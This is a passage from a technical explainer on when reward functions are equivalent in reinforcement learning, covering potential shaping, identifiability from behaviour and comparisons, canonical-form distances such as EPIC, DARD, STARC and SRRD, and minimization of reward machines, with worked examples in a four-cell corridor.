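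Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after S′, the usual symbol for the next state. The same history can earn different rewards under the two programs. For example, an agent that succeeds at once collects 1 under the first and 0 under the second. But the agent can choose only whether to try, not whether it slips, and a try earns the same reward on average under both programs.

The slippery corridor does not meet Jenner and colleagues' condition, because staying in cell 3 and reaching the coin are two outcomes of the same action, and no other action can produce either of them. If the observer knows the exact odds, some changes other than shaping also leave behaviour unchanged.

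A move with probability 0 contributes nothing to the average, so S'-redistribution can set its reward to any value. S'-redistribution is impossible if a grammar's programs can read only the state and the action, not the outcome. Such a grammar has fewer duplicates, but it cannot express "1 if this attempt succeeds" separately from "0.8 for trying".

### When two reward functions rank every policy alike

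Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment with a given discount, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and colleagues had left this question for future work.

A policy can be represented as a list of how often it is expected to make each move, with later moves discounted. Its expected return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Because this sum is linear, two reward functions can rank all policies the same way only if the returns under one are a positive multiple of the returns under the other, plus a constant. Scaling the rewards multiplies the returns, and shaping and S'-redistribution are the changes that add the same constant to every policy's return.

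Program E, which gives −1 for every step, looks different from A but can be derived from it by multiplying A's rewards by 9 and then shaping them with a potential of 10 in cells 1 to 3 and 0 in the coin's cell. An ordinary move then gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last move gives 9 + 0 − 10 = −1. This would not work if the corridor had a trapdoor, because the potential would have to be 0 there as well. Jumping in would give −10 under the transformed A but −1 under E.

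A simple way to compare programs is to work out how much return the agent loses by going left once and then acting optimally. A new program, H, gives a reward of −1 for every move left and no other rewards.

| Program | Loss in cell 1 | Loss in cell 2 | Loss in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and F | 0.081 | 0.171 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.162 | 0.342 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.729 | 1.539 | 1.71 |
| G | 5.081 | 0.171 | 0.19 |
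| H | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that these losses determine the reward function up to shaping and S'-redistribution. Programs with identical rows therefore differ only in those two ways. C's row is twice A's and E's is nine times A's, so both rank policies as A does. G's row is not a multiple of A's because its first number is far too large, so G ranks some imperfect policies differently.

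### Changes that preserve only the best behaviour

In all five rows, going right is still the only optimal action in every cell, because going left always lowers the return. Skalse and colleagues use the term "optimality-preserving transformation" for a change that keeps the same actions optimal.

To change a reward function without changing its optimal policies, we first assign any number ψ(s) to each non-final state as its new optimal return, and 0 to the states where an episode ends. For each action that was optimal before, we choose rewards so that the expected reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state equals ψ(s). For every other action, we make that total smaller than ψ(s) by any amount. The old optimal actions are then the only ones that achieve the new optimal return. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies in an environment exactly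 when a change of this kind turns one into the other.

H comes from setting ψ to 0 everywhere. Moves to the right must then give a reward of 0, and moves to the left can give any negative reward. G keeps A's optimal returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and only lowers the reward for bumping into the wall.

Potential shaping can also turn A into a program with no positive rewards. If the potentials are A's optimal returns, every move to the right gives 0, and moves to the left give −0.081, −0.171 and −0.19. Klassen's slides recommend potentials close to these because they make learning easy. An agent can then find the best action by looking one move ahead. H looks almost the same and preserves the best policy, but its penalties don't match how much each mistake lowers the return under A, so it doesn't preserve the ranking of the other policies.

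### What different data leave open

How many of these changes an observer can detect depends on the data. Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function that takes a reward function and returns what the observer would see, given unlimited data. One such function returns the optimal policy, and another returns the probabilities with which a person prefers one recording to another. Each source groups together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. From the data alone, the observer can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member it is.

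The sets below are for one known environment with a known discount. The last column lists which of programs C to H the data could not distinguish from A in the ordinary corridor.

| Data | Changes that remain undetected | Same data as A |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | C, D, E, F, G, H |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Shaping and S'-redistribution | D, F |
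| A maximum-entropy policy with a known weight on randomness | Shaping and S'-redistribution | D, F |
| Histories sampled from either of these noisy policies | The same, plus any change to moves the agent can never reach | D, F |
| Histories sampled from that optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations in the states it visits, and more elsewhere | C, D, E, F, G, H |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of histories | Changes to impossible moves | F |
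| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling and changes to impossible moves, and more in some environments | C, F |

A maximum-entropy agent, which gets a bonus for acting randomly, doesn't generally behave like a Boltzmann-rational agent with the same goal, because it values states partly for how much freedom they leave it to act randomly. But the same changes to the reward function leave its behaviour unchanged.

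Sampled histories from an optimal agent leave more programs possible because the agent avoids some places. Suppose the agent never enters a side room off cell 2. A program could put a prize of 100 in that room, one move from the door, and still fit the histories if it also gave a penalty of 90 at the door. The prize would be worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 on entry, which the penalty would cancel, so the coin would remain the better choice. Noisy agents eventually enter every room they can reach, so their histories reveal much more about the reward.

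In a fragment comparison, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. These comparisons can reveal shaping because a fragment can be as short as one move. For example, a step from cell 1 to cell 2 is worth no more than an empty recording under A, but 0.9 more under D.

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. In the noisy model, the person makes more mistakes when two fragments are close in value, so the rate of mistakes shows the size of the gap. If β is 1, someone who compares taking the coin with a move that earns nothing will pick the coin about 73% of the time under A and 88% under C. Someone who never makes mistakes picks it every time under both. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Real raters' mistakes need not follow any such formula,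 so it would be unwise to count on this advantage with them.

### The same record under two assumptions

The table treats the agent's rationality as known, but in practice the observer assumes it. Which programs are grouped as equivalent depends on this assumption. Suppose an agent walks straight to the coin in all ten episodes, and the observer is deciding between A and G.

If the observer assumes that the agent is optimal, A and G predict this record equally well, and further episodes will not help tell them apart. If the observer instead assumes noisy rationality with β at 10, the agent should bump the wall on about 31% of its choices in cell 1 under A, but only about once in 10²² choices under G. Ten walks without a bump are therefore about 40 times as likely under G as under A, and the observer would conclude that the agent probably dislikes the wall.

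That conclusion could easily be wrong. An optimal agent with goal A produces the same ten walks, and the apparent dislike of the wall comes entirely from assuming that the agent should have made mistakes. Adding "10 for the coin" to the list would reveal the problem. With β at 10, this program makes mistakes rare in every cell. G makes them rare only at the wall and still predicts that the agent turns back about 15% of the time in cell 2. Ten straight walks therefore fit "10 for the coin" about 21 times better than G. Since "10 for the coin" ranks policies as A does, an observer who underestimates β can still get the ranking right, provided the grammar includes larger rewards.

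So an observer should not merge A and G merely because an optimal agent would treat them alike, unless the observer has good reason to think the agent is optimal. Keeping them separate adds only one hypothesis.

### Whether the data suffice for a purpose

Each use of the inferred goal also divides reward functions into sets, with two functions in the same set if they are interchangeable for that use. Skalse and colleagues compare data with uses by asking whether one division refines the other. Data suffice for a use if any two reward functions that produce the same data are interchangeable for that use. In symbols, where f(R) is the data and g(R) is the result the observer needs, f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

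A Boltzmann-rational policy passes this test for ranking policies in the same environment, because the shaping and S'-redistribution it leaves undetermined don't affect the ranking. An optimal policy passes it for finding optimal policies but fails it for ranking them; A and G are a counterexample. Neither policy is enough to predict behaviour on a floor with a different grip, where a program that rewards slipping would no longer be equivalent to one that rewards the coin.

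Noise-free comparisons may not be enough even to find an optimal policy. Suppose a person prefers the coin to the key and the key to nothing. That order does not determine whether they would prefer getting the key for certain to a 50% chance of getting the coin, and the best policy in a random environment may depend on that preference.

The observer can't use further computation to distinguish two reward functions that produce the same data, because anything calculated from the data will be the same for both. If the observer can't distinguish success from slipping using Q-values, then a policy, a ranking or a set of simulated histories derived from those Q-values won't help.

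Neither Q-values nor returns are always the better source for telling programs apart. In the slippery corridor, the program that rewards the coin and the one that rewards slipping have identical Q-values, but their returns over complete episodes differ. In the ordinary corridor, A and D have identical returns from cell 1, but their Q-values in cell 2 differ by 1. An observer with both kinds of data could distinguish both pairs.

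## Canonical forms for reward functions

An observer with 10,000 candidate programs would need about 50 million comparisons to check every pair for equivalence. With a canonical form, the observer instead computes one standard result for each program, and two programs are equivalent exactly when their results match.

Reducing reward functions to a canonical form only works if equivalent reward functions always give the same result and inequivalent ones always give different results. Each condition is trivial to satisfy alone, the first by replacing every reward function with 0 and the second by leaving every reward function unchanged.

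The main obstacle is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The observer doesn't know Φ. But suppose there is some number P(s), calculated from the reward function itself, that falls by exactly Φ(s) whenever someone shapes the rewards with Φ. Then

R(s, a, s′) + γP(s′) − P(s)

is the same before and after shaping, because the changes in P cancel the changes in R. The methods below differ mainly in what they use for P.

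### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a method called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. For P(s) it uses the average reward for leaving s with a random action and landing in a random state, whether or not any action really leads there. If X is a random action and Y and Z are independent random states, the canonical reward is

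R(s, a, s′) + mean[γR(s′, X, Y) − R(s, X, Y) − γR(Z, X, Y)].

Shaping lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), as required, but also raises it by gamma times the average potential. This second change is the same for every s, and the last term removes it.

Suppose all cells and actions in the corridor are equally likely, and program A gives no reward for jumps out of cell 4. Taking the coin has a raw reward of 1 under A and −1 under D, but a canonical reward of 0.58 under both. The step from cell 1 to cell 2 has a raw reward of 0 under A and 0.9 under D, but a canonical reward of −0.19 under both. To calculate the canonical rewards, the observer has to work out the reward each program would give for jumping from cell 1 straight to the coin.

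Gleave and colleagues include such jumps deliberately, because a move impossible in one environment may be possible in another. EPIC can therefore be computed without knowing where actions lead. If the states record where the coin is, EPIC can also distinguish A from F, because the average includes situations where the coin is not in cell 4.

The theory assumes that episodes never end, which can give wrong results in the corridor. Program E gives −1 for every step. If the observer also counts −1 for jumps out of cell 4, every move has a canonical reward of −1 − 0.9 + 1 + 0.9 = 0, so E has the same canonical form as a program that never rewards anything. That would be correct in an endless environment, because the agent would receive the same total reward whatever it did. But in the corridor, E makes the agent hurry to the coin. To capture this difference, the observer has to treat the end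 of the episode as a state in which every program gives 0 from then on.

Impossible moves are a bigger problem if the reward function is a neural network trained on data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains nothing similar, so the network's reward for the jump is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC averages many such values into its result. A goal program like "1 for reaching the coin" is less vulnerable, because it assigns a definite reward to a jump onto the coin.

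### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment. Let Y be a state that can follow s after a random action X, and let Z be a state that can follow s′. The transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + mean[γR(s′, X, Z) − R(s, X, Y) − γR(Y, X, Z)].

Shaping cancels again, but the last term gives the reward for moving from Y to Z, even though Z follows s′ and may not be reachable from Y in one step. For the step from cell 1 to cell 2, Y can be cell 1 and Z can be cell 3, so the formula still includes a jump over cell 2. Replacing Z with a state that follows Y would stop the potentials from cancelling. Wulfe and colleagues argue that these jumps are at least short, and report that learned reward functions worked acceptably despite them in their experiments.

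In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DARD's output is not in general a shaped version of its input, because the last term depends on both s and s′ in a way that shaping can't. The output may even rank policies differently from the input. Nobody has shown that two rewards with the same DARD output must be equivalent, so DARD may not meet the second requirement of a canonical form. Applying DARD twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

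Skalse and colleagues also give an example in which DARD fails to treat equivalent goals as equivalent. Three states form a loop, and every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions give zero reward for every possible move but differ on impossible ones. Every policy has a return of 0 under both, so the two functions rank policies identically, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

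### Value-adjusted levelling

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of methods for comparing reward functions in a known environment. Its canonical forms must remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, since neither affects how a reward function ranks policies in that environment.

The easiest one to compute is value-adjusted levelling. The observer picks any policy and uses it for every program. V(s) is the return that this policy would earn from s under the program in question. The canonical reward for taking action a in state s is then

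mean over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V takes the place of P. Shaping lowers the return from s by Φ(s) under any policy, so the shaping terms cancel. Averaging over next states removes S′-redistribution, which by definition leaves that average unchanged. In the slippery corridor, "1 for the coin" and "4 for slipping" therefore get identical tables. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping, not S′-redistribution.

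The converse holds because the canonical reward is a shaped and redistributed version of the original. If two programs have the same canonical reward, shaping and redistribution alone can turn the first program into that reward, and that reward into the second program.

Suppose the policy in the ordinary corridor is "always right". Under program A, it earns 0.81 from cell 1, 0.9 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3. Every move to the right then has a canonical reward of 0. For example, the last one gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Bumping into the wall gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. Moving from cell 2 to cell 1 gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and moving from cell 3 to cell 2 gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19.

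Under D, the same policy earns 0.81, −0.1 and −1 from the three cells. The move from cell 3 to cell 2 has a raw reward of −1.1, so its canonical reward is −1.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 1 = −0.19, the same as under A.

| Program | Wall bump | Cell 2 to 1 | Cell 3 to 2 | The three numbers after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and F | −0.081 | −0.171 | −0.19 | −0.302, −0.638, −0.709 |
| C | −0.162 | −0.342 | −0.38 | −0.302, −0.638, −0.709 |
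| E | −0.729 | −1.539 | −1.71 | −0.302, −0.638, −0.709 |
| G | −5.081 | −0.171 | −0.19 | −0.999, −0.034, −0.037 |
| H | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.577, −0.577, −0.577 |

The unscaled numbers are the negated losses from going left, because always going right is optimal under all these programs. F matches A only because the coin never moves in this corridor.

The choice of policy changes the table but not which programs match. With "always left", the agent never reaches the coin, so V is 0 everywhere under A, and A is its own canonical form. D also becomes "1 for the coin", C becomes "2 for the coin" and E becomes "9 for the coin". G's canonical form gives rewards of 9.5 for leaving cell 1, 8.55 for going from cell 2 to cell 3, and 41.5 for the coin.

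The observer must use the same policy for every program, as Skalse and colleagues stress in a later summary. Someone who used "always right" for A and "always left" for D would get two different tables for equivalent goals.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that calculating V can take about as much computation as finding a good policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. This is a reasonable objection for large environments, but in a small one the observer only has to do most of the work once, because the return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights depend on the environment and not on the program. For "always right" from cell 1, the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81 on the three moves. The observer can store these weights and reuse them for thousands of programs.

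### The smallest member of the class

Another option is to choose the equivalent reward function whose values are smallest overall. Jenner and colleagues do this for potential shaping, measuring size by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards, optionally with a weight on each move.

They also describe this reward function in terms of flow. For each state, add up the rewards on the moves out of it and subtract gamma times the rewards on the moves into it. With equal weights, the result is the divergence of the reward function at that state:

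div R(s) = sum of R over moves out of s − γ × sum of R over moves into s.

Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function can be split in exactly one way into a potential-shaping term and a reward function whose divergence is 0 everywhere. The divergence-free part is the canonical form. It is also the smallest member of its class, because it is at right angles to every shaping term, so adding any shaping makes it larger.

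For the corridor, with a potential of 0 at the coin, the divergence-free version of A is:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wall bump | −0.092 |
| Cell 1 to 2 | −0.083 |
| Cell 2 to 1 | −0.103 |
| Cell 2 to 3 | −0.075 |
| Cell 3 to 2 | −0.114 |
| Cell 3 to the coin | 0.047 |

The rewards for moves out of cell 2 sum to −0.177. The rewards for moves into it sum to −0.197, and 0.9 times that is also −0.177, so the divergence is 0. The L2 norm of this table is 0.216, compared with 0.268 for the "always right" table and 1 for A as written.

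This method uses only moves that the environment allows, and its output is always equivalent to its input, so it avoids the objections to both EPIC and DARD. But it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. STARC includes a version that does, by finding the smallest reward function among those that differ from the input only by shaping or S′-redistribution. In a deterministic corridor, this version gives the same result, except that it also sets the rewards for impossible moves to zero.

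Skalse and Abate point out that if a reward function's size is measured by its largest single reward, several members of a class can tie for smallest, and the observer would need another rule to choose between them. Under the L2 norm, each class always has exactly one smallest member. This norm is convenient for proofs, but Skalse and colleagues consider value-adjusted levelling much easier to estimate in a large environment.

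### Removing scale

To merge C and E with A, the observer divides every table by its L2 norm. A's norm is 0.268, so its entry of −0.081 becomes −0.302, and C and E then have exactly the same three numbers as A. G's norm is 5.087, nearly all of it from the fine, so its table still differs from theirs after the division.

Other measures of size also work, such as the gap between the best and worst expected returns that any policy can get, which is 0.81 for A. If a table is all zeros, every policy gets the same return, and the observer leaves the table unchanged rather than dividing by 0.

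Scaling the tables to the same size also makes the distance between them a measure of how differently the goals rank policies. Half the L2 distance runs from 0, for goals that rank policies identically, to 1, for goals that rank them in exactly the opposite order. In the corridor, this value is 0.16 between H and A and 0.57 between G and A. All three goals have the same optimal policies, but H's ranking of the other policies is much closer to A's than G's is.

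EPIC handles differences in scale by using the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If the correlation between two canonical rewards is ρ, their distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Doubling every reward doesn't change the correlation, so the distance between A and C is again 0.

An observer who knows β, the agent's sensitivity to differences in value, may want to skip this step, because C then predicts fewer mistakes than A.

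### What a distance guarantees

Distances between reward functions matter because a small distance should mean that an agent loses little by pursuing one goal instead of the other. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the return lost under the true goal.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimising R₂ instead of R₁ has a regret of at most

16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖ is the L2 norm of the rewards, and K measures how badly the observer's sample of moves covers the moves that optimal agents make. The bound holds even in environments that the observer has not seen, but it can be very loose. With a uniform sample, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or 32 in the corridor. At a discount of 0.9, the bound multiplies the distance by 5,120 and then by the norm of the rewards. The most an agent can earn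 under A is 0.81.

Skalse and colleagues object to the norm in particular. Shaping A with potentials in the thousands would make its rewards very large, but the gap between its best and worst returns would still be only 0.81. They prefer to compare regret with that gap, and they prove that no regret bound based on it holds for EPIC.

Every STARC distance provably gives both a lower and an upper bound on how much return an agent can lose under R₁ by switching from one policy to another that R₂ rates at least as highly. The largest possible loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R₁, lies between two positive constant multiples of the distance between R₁ and R₂.

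A and G show how large that loss can be. G ranks the aimless agent, which never reaches the coin, above the clumsy one. Switching from the clumsy agent to the aimless one loses about 0.74 under A, which is 91% of the largest possible loss.

EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that some pairs of goals have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments at once. For example, if the agent lands in a random state whatever it does, and rewards depend only on the states, all policies earn the same and regret is always 0. STARC avoids this problem by calculating a new distance for each environment. That is sensible if the observer knows where the goal will apply, but it loses much of EPIC's usefulness for predicting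 problems in environments the observer hasn't seen.

Skalse and colleagues also tested how well the distances predict regret. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions under 223 measures, and calculated each measure's correlation with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for value-adjusted levelling. Eight of the ten best measures used value-adjusted levelling.

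The choice of norms for measuring size and distance also affected the correlation. Using the sum of absolute values instead of the L2 norm raised it to 0.873 for value-adjusted levelling, while one pairing of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. All STARC distances agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that significant improvements on them are unlikely, but their results suggest that the constant factors still matter in practice.

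In a second experiment, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The shaped copy still ranked closest, followed by a reward with a second target, a random reward and the exact opposite. The estimates were therefore good enough to rank candidates by similarity, but an observer who merged only programs with matching estimated canonical forms would have missed the duplicate.

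### When the observer has seen few moves

Sampling causes a different problem if most moves are missing from the data. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 different moves. The usual sample-based version of EPIC divides by the expected number of moves even when some are missing, which distorts its averages.

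Nyanhongo and colleagues show that EPIC's canonical reward can vary widely when moves are missing from the sample. They took a constant reward in an environment with eight states, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and computed the canonical reward for one move. The result should always be 0, and it was when the sample included every move. The standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the moves missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

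Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance or SRRD, starts from averages over states that actually follow one another in the data. These leave some shaping behind, so the formula adds four more averages to cancel it. Let N₁ be the states that follow s′, N₂ the states that follow s, N₃ all the starting states in the sample and N₄ the states that follow those. N₅ and N₆ are the states that follow N₁ and N₂. If R(N, N′) is the average reward for moving from one group to another, the canonical reward is

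R(s, a, s′) + γR(s′, N₁) − R(s, N₂) − γR(N₃, N₄) + γ²R(N₁, N₅) − γR(N₂, N₆) + γR(N₃, N₆) − γ²R(N₄, N₅).

Each group's potential now appears twice, with opposite signs. Only the last two averages pair states that might not follow one another, and the sample will usually contain at least some of the moves those averages use.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove bounds on the shaping that remains when such moves are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. Each error is relative to Z times the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. Multiplying by that amount limits the leftover shaping to 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD, and 4M for EPIC. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SRRD leaves less shaping behind than DARD, even though SRRD's relative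 bound is smaller.

The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward function with samples from a shaped copy, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD's distance approached 0 with fewer sampled moves than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable moves, and EPIC was only slightly better than comparing the raw rewards directly.

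They then tried to identify which agent each reward function came from. Given an unlabelled reward function, a classifier found the most similar labelled ones and took a majority vote of their labels. They tested this in seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four sources of rewards in each. The classifier was significantly more accurate with SRRD than with EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases, and than with DARD in 24.

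| Setting and source of rewards | Raw rewards | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, handwritten | 69.8% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 75.8% |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5% | 67.4% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| StarCraft II, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Hospital records, handwritten | 53.5% | 56.5% | 57.3% | 59.2% |

The advantage was generally smaller for rewards inferred from behaviour, which may differ in ways other than shaping. In some settings, including the gridworld and the hospital records, the researchers had added shaping to the handwritten rewards, which favours a method designed to remove it. They did not test SRRD against value-adjusted levelling, so the experiments don't show which is better when data are scarce.

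### A form to compare and a form to read

None of these methods is designed to produce a result that a person can understand. The divergence-free version of A, for example, has six different rewards, and it is hard to tell from them that the agent wants a coin.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search the same equivalence class for a member that is easy to read. They represent the potential with a table or a small neural network and adjust it to minimise an objective. One objective penalises rewards far from 0, in the hope that only a few moves will stand out. Another penalises large changes in reward from one move to the next. Since no single objective captures readability, they suggest computing several versions and letting the user choose.

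In one experiment, a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid was disguised with different kinds of shaping, including random potentials. The search recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also helped with mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

It was less successful with reward functions learned from demonstrations or preferences, which still looked noisy afterwards in the grid. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one, since the search would otherwise have simplified them. If so, the noise is useful information about errors in the learned reward.

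Minimising the sum of absolute rewards doesn't always give the most natural description of a goal. In the four-cell corridor, the absolute rewards under A add up to 1. Shaping A with the values of "always right" gives the table of three small penalties, which add up to 0.442, and no other potential gives a lower total. A search that minimised this total would therefore produce the description "don't go left", with a different penalty in each cell. Minimising the number of moves with nonzero rewards would favour A, which has one. But this number doesn't change smoothly with the potential, so Jenner and Gleave's method of gradual adjustment can't minimise it directly.

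Even a readable table only lists rewards for moves between cells and has no term for "coin", so it is not a goal program. The grammar may have no short program that produces those numbers, or none of any length. A search should therefore use the scaled table as a key for finding duplicates and keep a short program, such as "1 for reaching the coin", as the representative.

The key should also include the environment and the discount, because the table depends on both. Exact fractions are safer than decimals, since rounding can make the tables for A and E differ in the last digit after scaling. If the coin moves to cell 2, the observer needs the programs to compute new tables, because the old table is the same for A and F and can't be used to tell which cell the agent will now head for.

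## Goals with memory: equivalent reward machines

The canonical tables in the corridor give each move a reward that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Some goals can't be written that way. Suppose a robot guards a building with four rooms, A, B, C and D (unrelated to the corridor programs), and should visit them repeatedly in that order. Entering D should earn 1 if the robot has already visited A, B and C in turn during that round, and 0 otherwise, so the latest move alone doesn't determine the reward.

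A reward machine solves this with a small memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) presents it as a type of finite state machine with a set of nodes, one of which is the start. A labelling function turns each state of the environment into an event, such as "in room A". For every node and event, the machine specifies a reward and the next node.

The patrol needs four nodes. Node 0 waits for A, node 1 for B, node 2 for C and node 3 for D. Any other event earns 0 and leaves the machine where it is. If the robot spends three moves in room A and then goes through B, C and D, the machine runs as follows:

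| Event | A | A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node afterwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine is now back at node 0, ready for the next round. If the robot had gone from A straight to D, the machine would have stayed at node 1 and the robot would have received no reward.

The robot's cell and the machine's node together hold all the information relevant to future rewards. An agent that observes both is therefore in an ordinary environment, where rewards don't depend on hidden history, as *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains. A building with 16 cells and a machine with four nodes make 64 combined states, and the earlier results about shaping apply to these states. The main limit is that the machine's memory is finite. Toro Icarte and Klassen's machines can express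 sequences, loops and conditionals, but "collect exactly as many keys as coins" would need a new node for every possible count.

Two reward machines may differ only in the names of their nodes. They may have different nodes but give the same rewards for every sequence of events. Or they may give different rewards and still lead to the same behaviour.

### Names and surplus nodes

With the start node fixed at 0, the other three nodes of the patrol machine can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. For a ten-node machine, there are 9! = 362,880 ways. A standard numbering removes this duplication. Starting from node 0, the observer goes through the nodes in numerical order, follows each node's events alphabetically, and gives each new node the next free number. Machines that differ only in their node names then have identical tables.

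Surplus nodes take more work to find. Consider a patrol machine with eight nodes, in which nodes 0 to 3 handle the first round and nodes 4 to 7 the second. D leads from node 3 to node 4, and from node 7 back to node 0. No sequence of events earns different rewards under this machine and the four-node one. Minimization discards any nodes that the start can't reach and then works by splitting groups:

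1. Group the nodes that give the same reward for each event. Nodes 3 and 7 give 1 for D, while the other six give 0 for everything.
2. Split a group if the same event takes its members to different groups. C takes nodes 2 and 6 into the group of 3 and 7 but leaves nodes 0, 1, 4 and 5 where they are, so 2 and 6 become a group of their own.
3. Repeat until no group splits. B now separates nodes 1 and 5 from nodes 0 and 4, and after that nothing changes.

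Each of the four remaining pairs has identical futures, so the observer can merge each pair into one node.

The smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its nodes. Two histories of events count as alike if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. Histories that end at the same node must be alike, so any machine must have at least one node for each class of alike histories, and the smallest machine has exactly one per class. The class of a history determines the reward for the next event and the class that follows, which fixes every arrow and reward in the smallest machine.

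Minimizing a reward machine and numbering its states in the standard way therefore gives a canonical form for the strictest test of equivalence, which requires the same reward on every history of events. The observer can always decide whether two reward machines pass this test, which is impossible for unrestricted programs.

### Shaping on the nodes

Automated reward shaping is one of the methods that Toro Icarte and Klassen build on reward machines. A designer can give each node u a potential Φ(u) and add γΦ(v) − Φ(u) to the reward for going from u to v. If the four nodes of the patrol have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the discount is 0.9, the rewards become:

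| Node | Reward for the event it waits for | Reward for any other event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.3 |

The quickest round now returns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.729 × 2 = 0.729. The original machine gives the same total because its single reward of 1 comes on the fourth event. The robot should behave identically under both, but minimization can't merge them because their rewards differ.

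Shaping can also stop minimization from removing surplus nodes. If nodes 4 to 7 of the eight-node machine have a potential of 1 and the rest have 0, the first round ends with a reward of 1.9 and the second with 0, and every other event in the second round gives a reward of −0.1. Minimization then keeps all eight nodes, even though the goal is still the same patrol.

Removing the shaping first solves this, much as value-adjusted levelling does. If the patrol never ends, let P(u) be the return from node u when event A repeats forever. The canonical reward for going from u to v is then R + γP(v) − P(u).

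In the original patrol machine, P is 0 at every node because A alone never completes a round, so the machine is already in canonical form. In the shaped four-node version, P is 0, −1, −2 and −3 at successive nodes. The reward for D at node 3 becomes −2 + 0.9 × 0 + 3 = 1, as it was before shaping, and the other rewards return to 0. With the same correction, both rounds of the eight-node machine end with a reward of 1, and minimization then reduces the machine to four nodes.

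Researchers on weighted automata, which attach a number to every transition, use the same two steps. *Pushing for weighted tree automata* (2017), which cites Mohri's 1997 work, describes pushing as moving weights along a path. With well-chosen weights, this puts a deterministic automaton into a canonical form. Ordinary minimization can then reduce the automaton by treating each weight as part of its transition's label.

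If the weight of a path is the sum of its transition weights, pushing replaces the weight w of a transition from u to v with w + V(v) − V(u), where V assigns a number to each node. This is potential shaping with a discount of 1. The parallel follows from the two formulas, but the 2017 paper does not claim it. With a discount gamma below 1, the potential at the next node, V(v), must be multiplied by gamma, or the terms no longer cancel.

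### Recovering a machine from behaviour

An observer usually has only a record of what the agent did, not a machine to minimize. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out how much of the machine such a record determines. Their observer knows the building and the event that each cell produces, and sees the cells the robot visits and the actions it takes, but not the rewards or nodes. The robot follows a maximum-entropy policy, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so every possible history eventually appears in the data.

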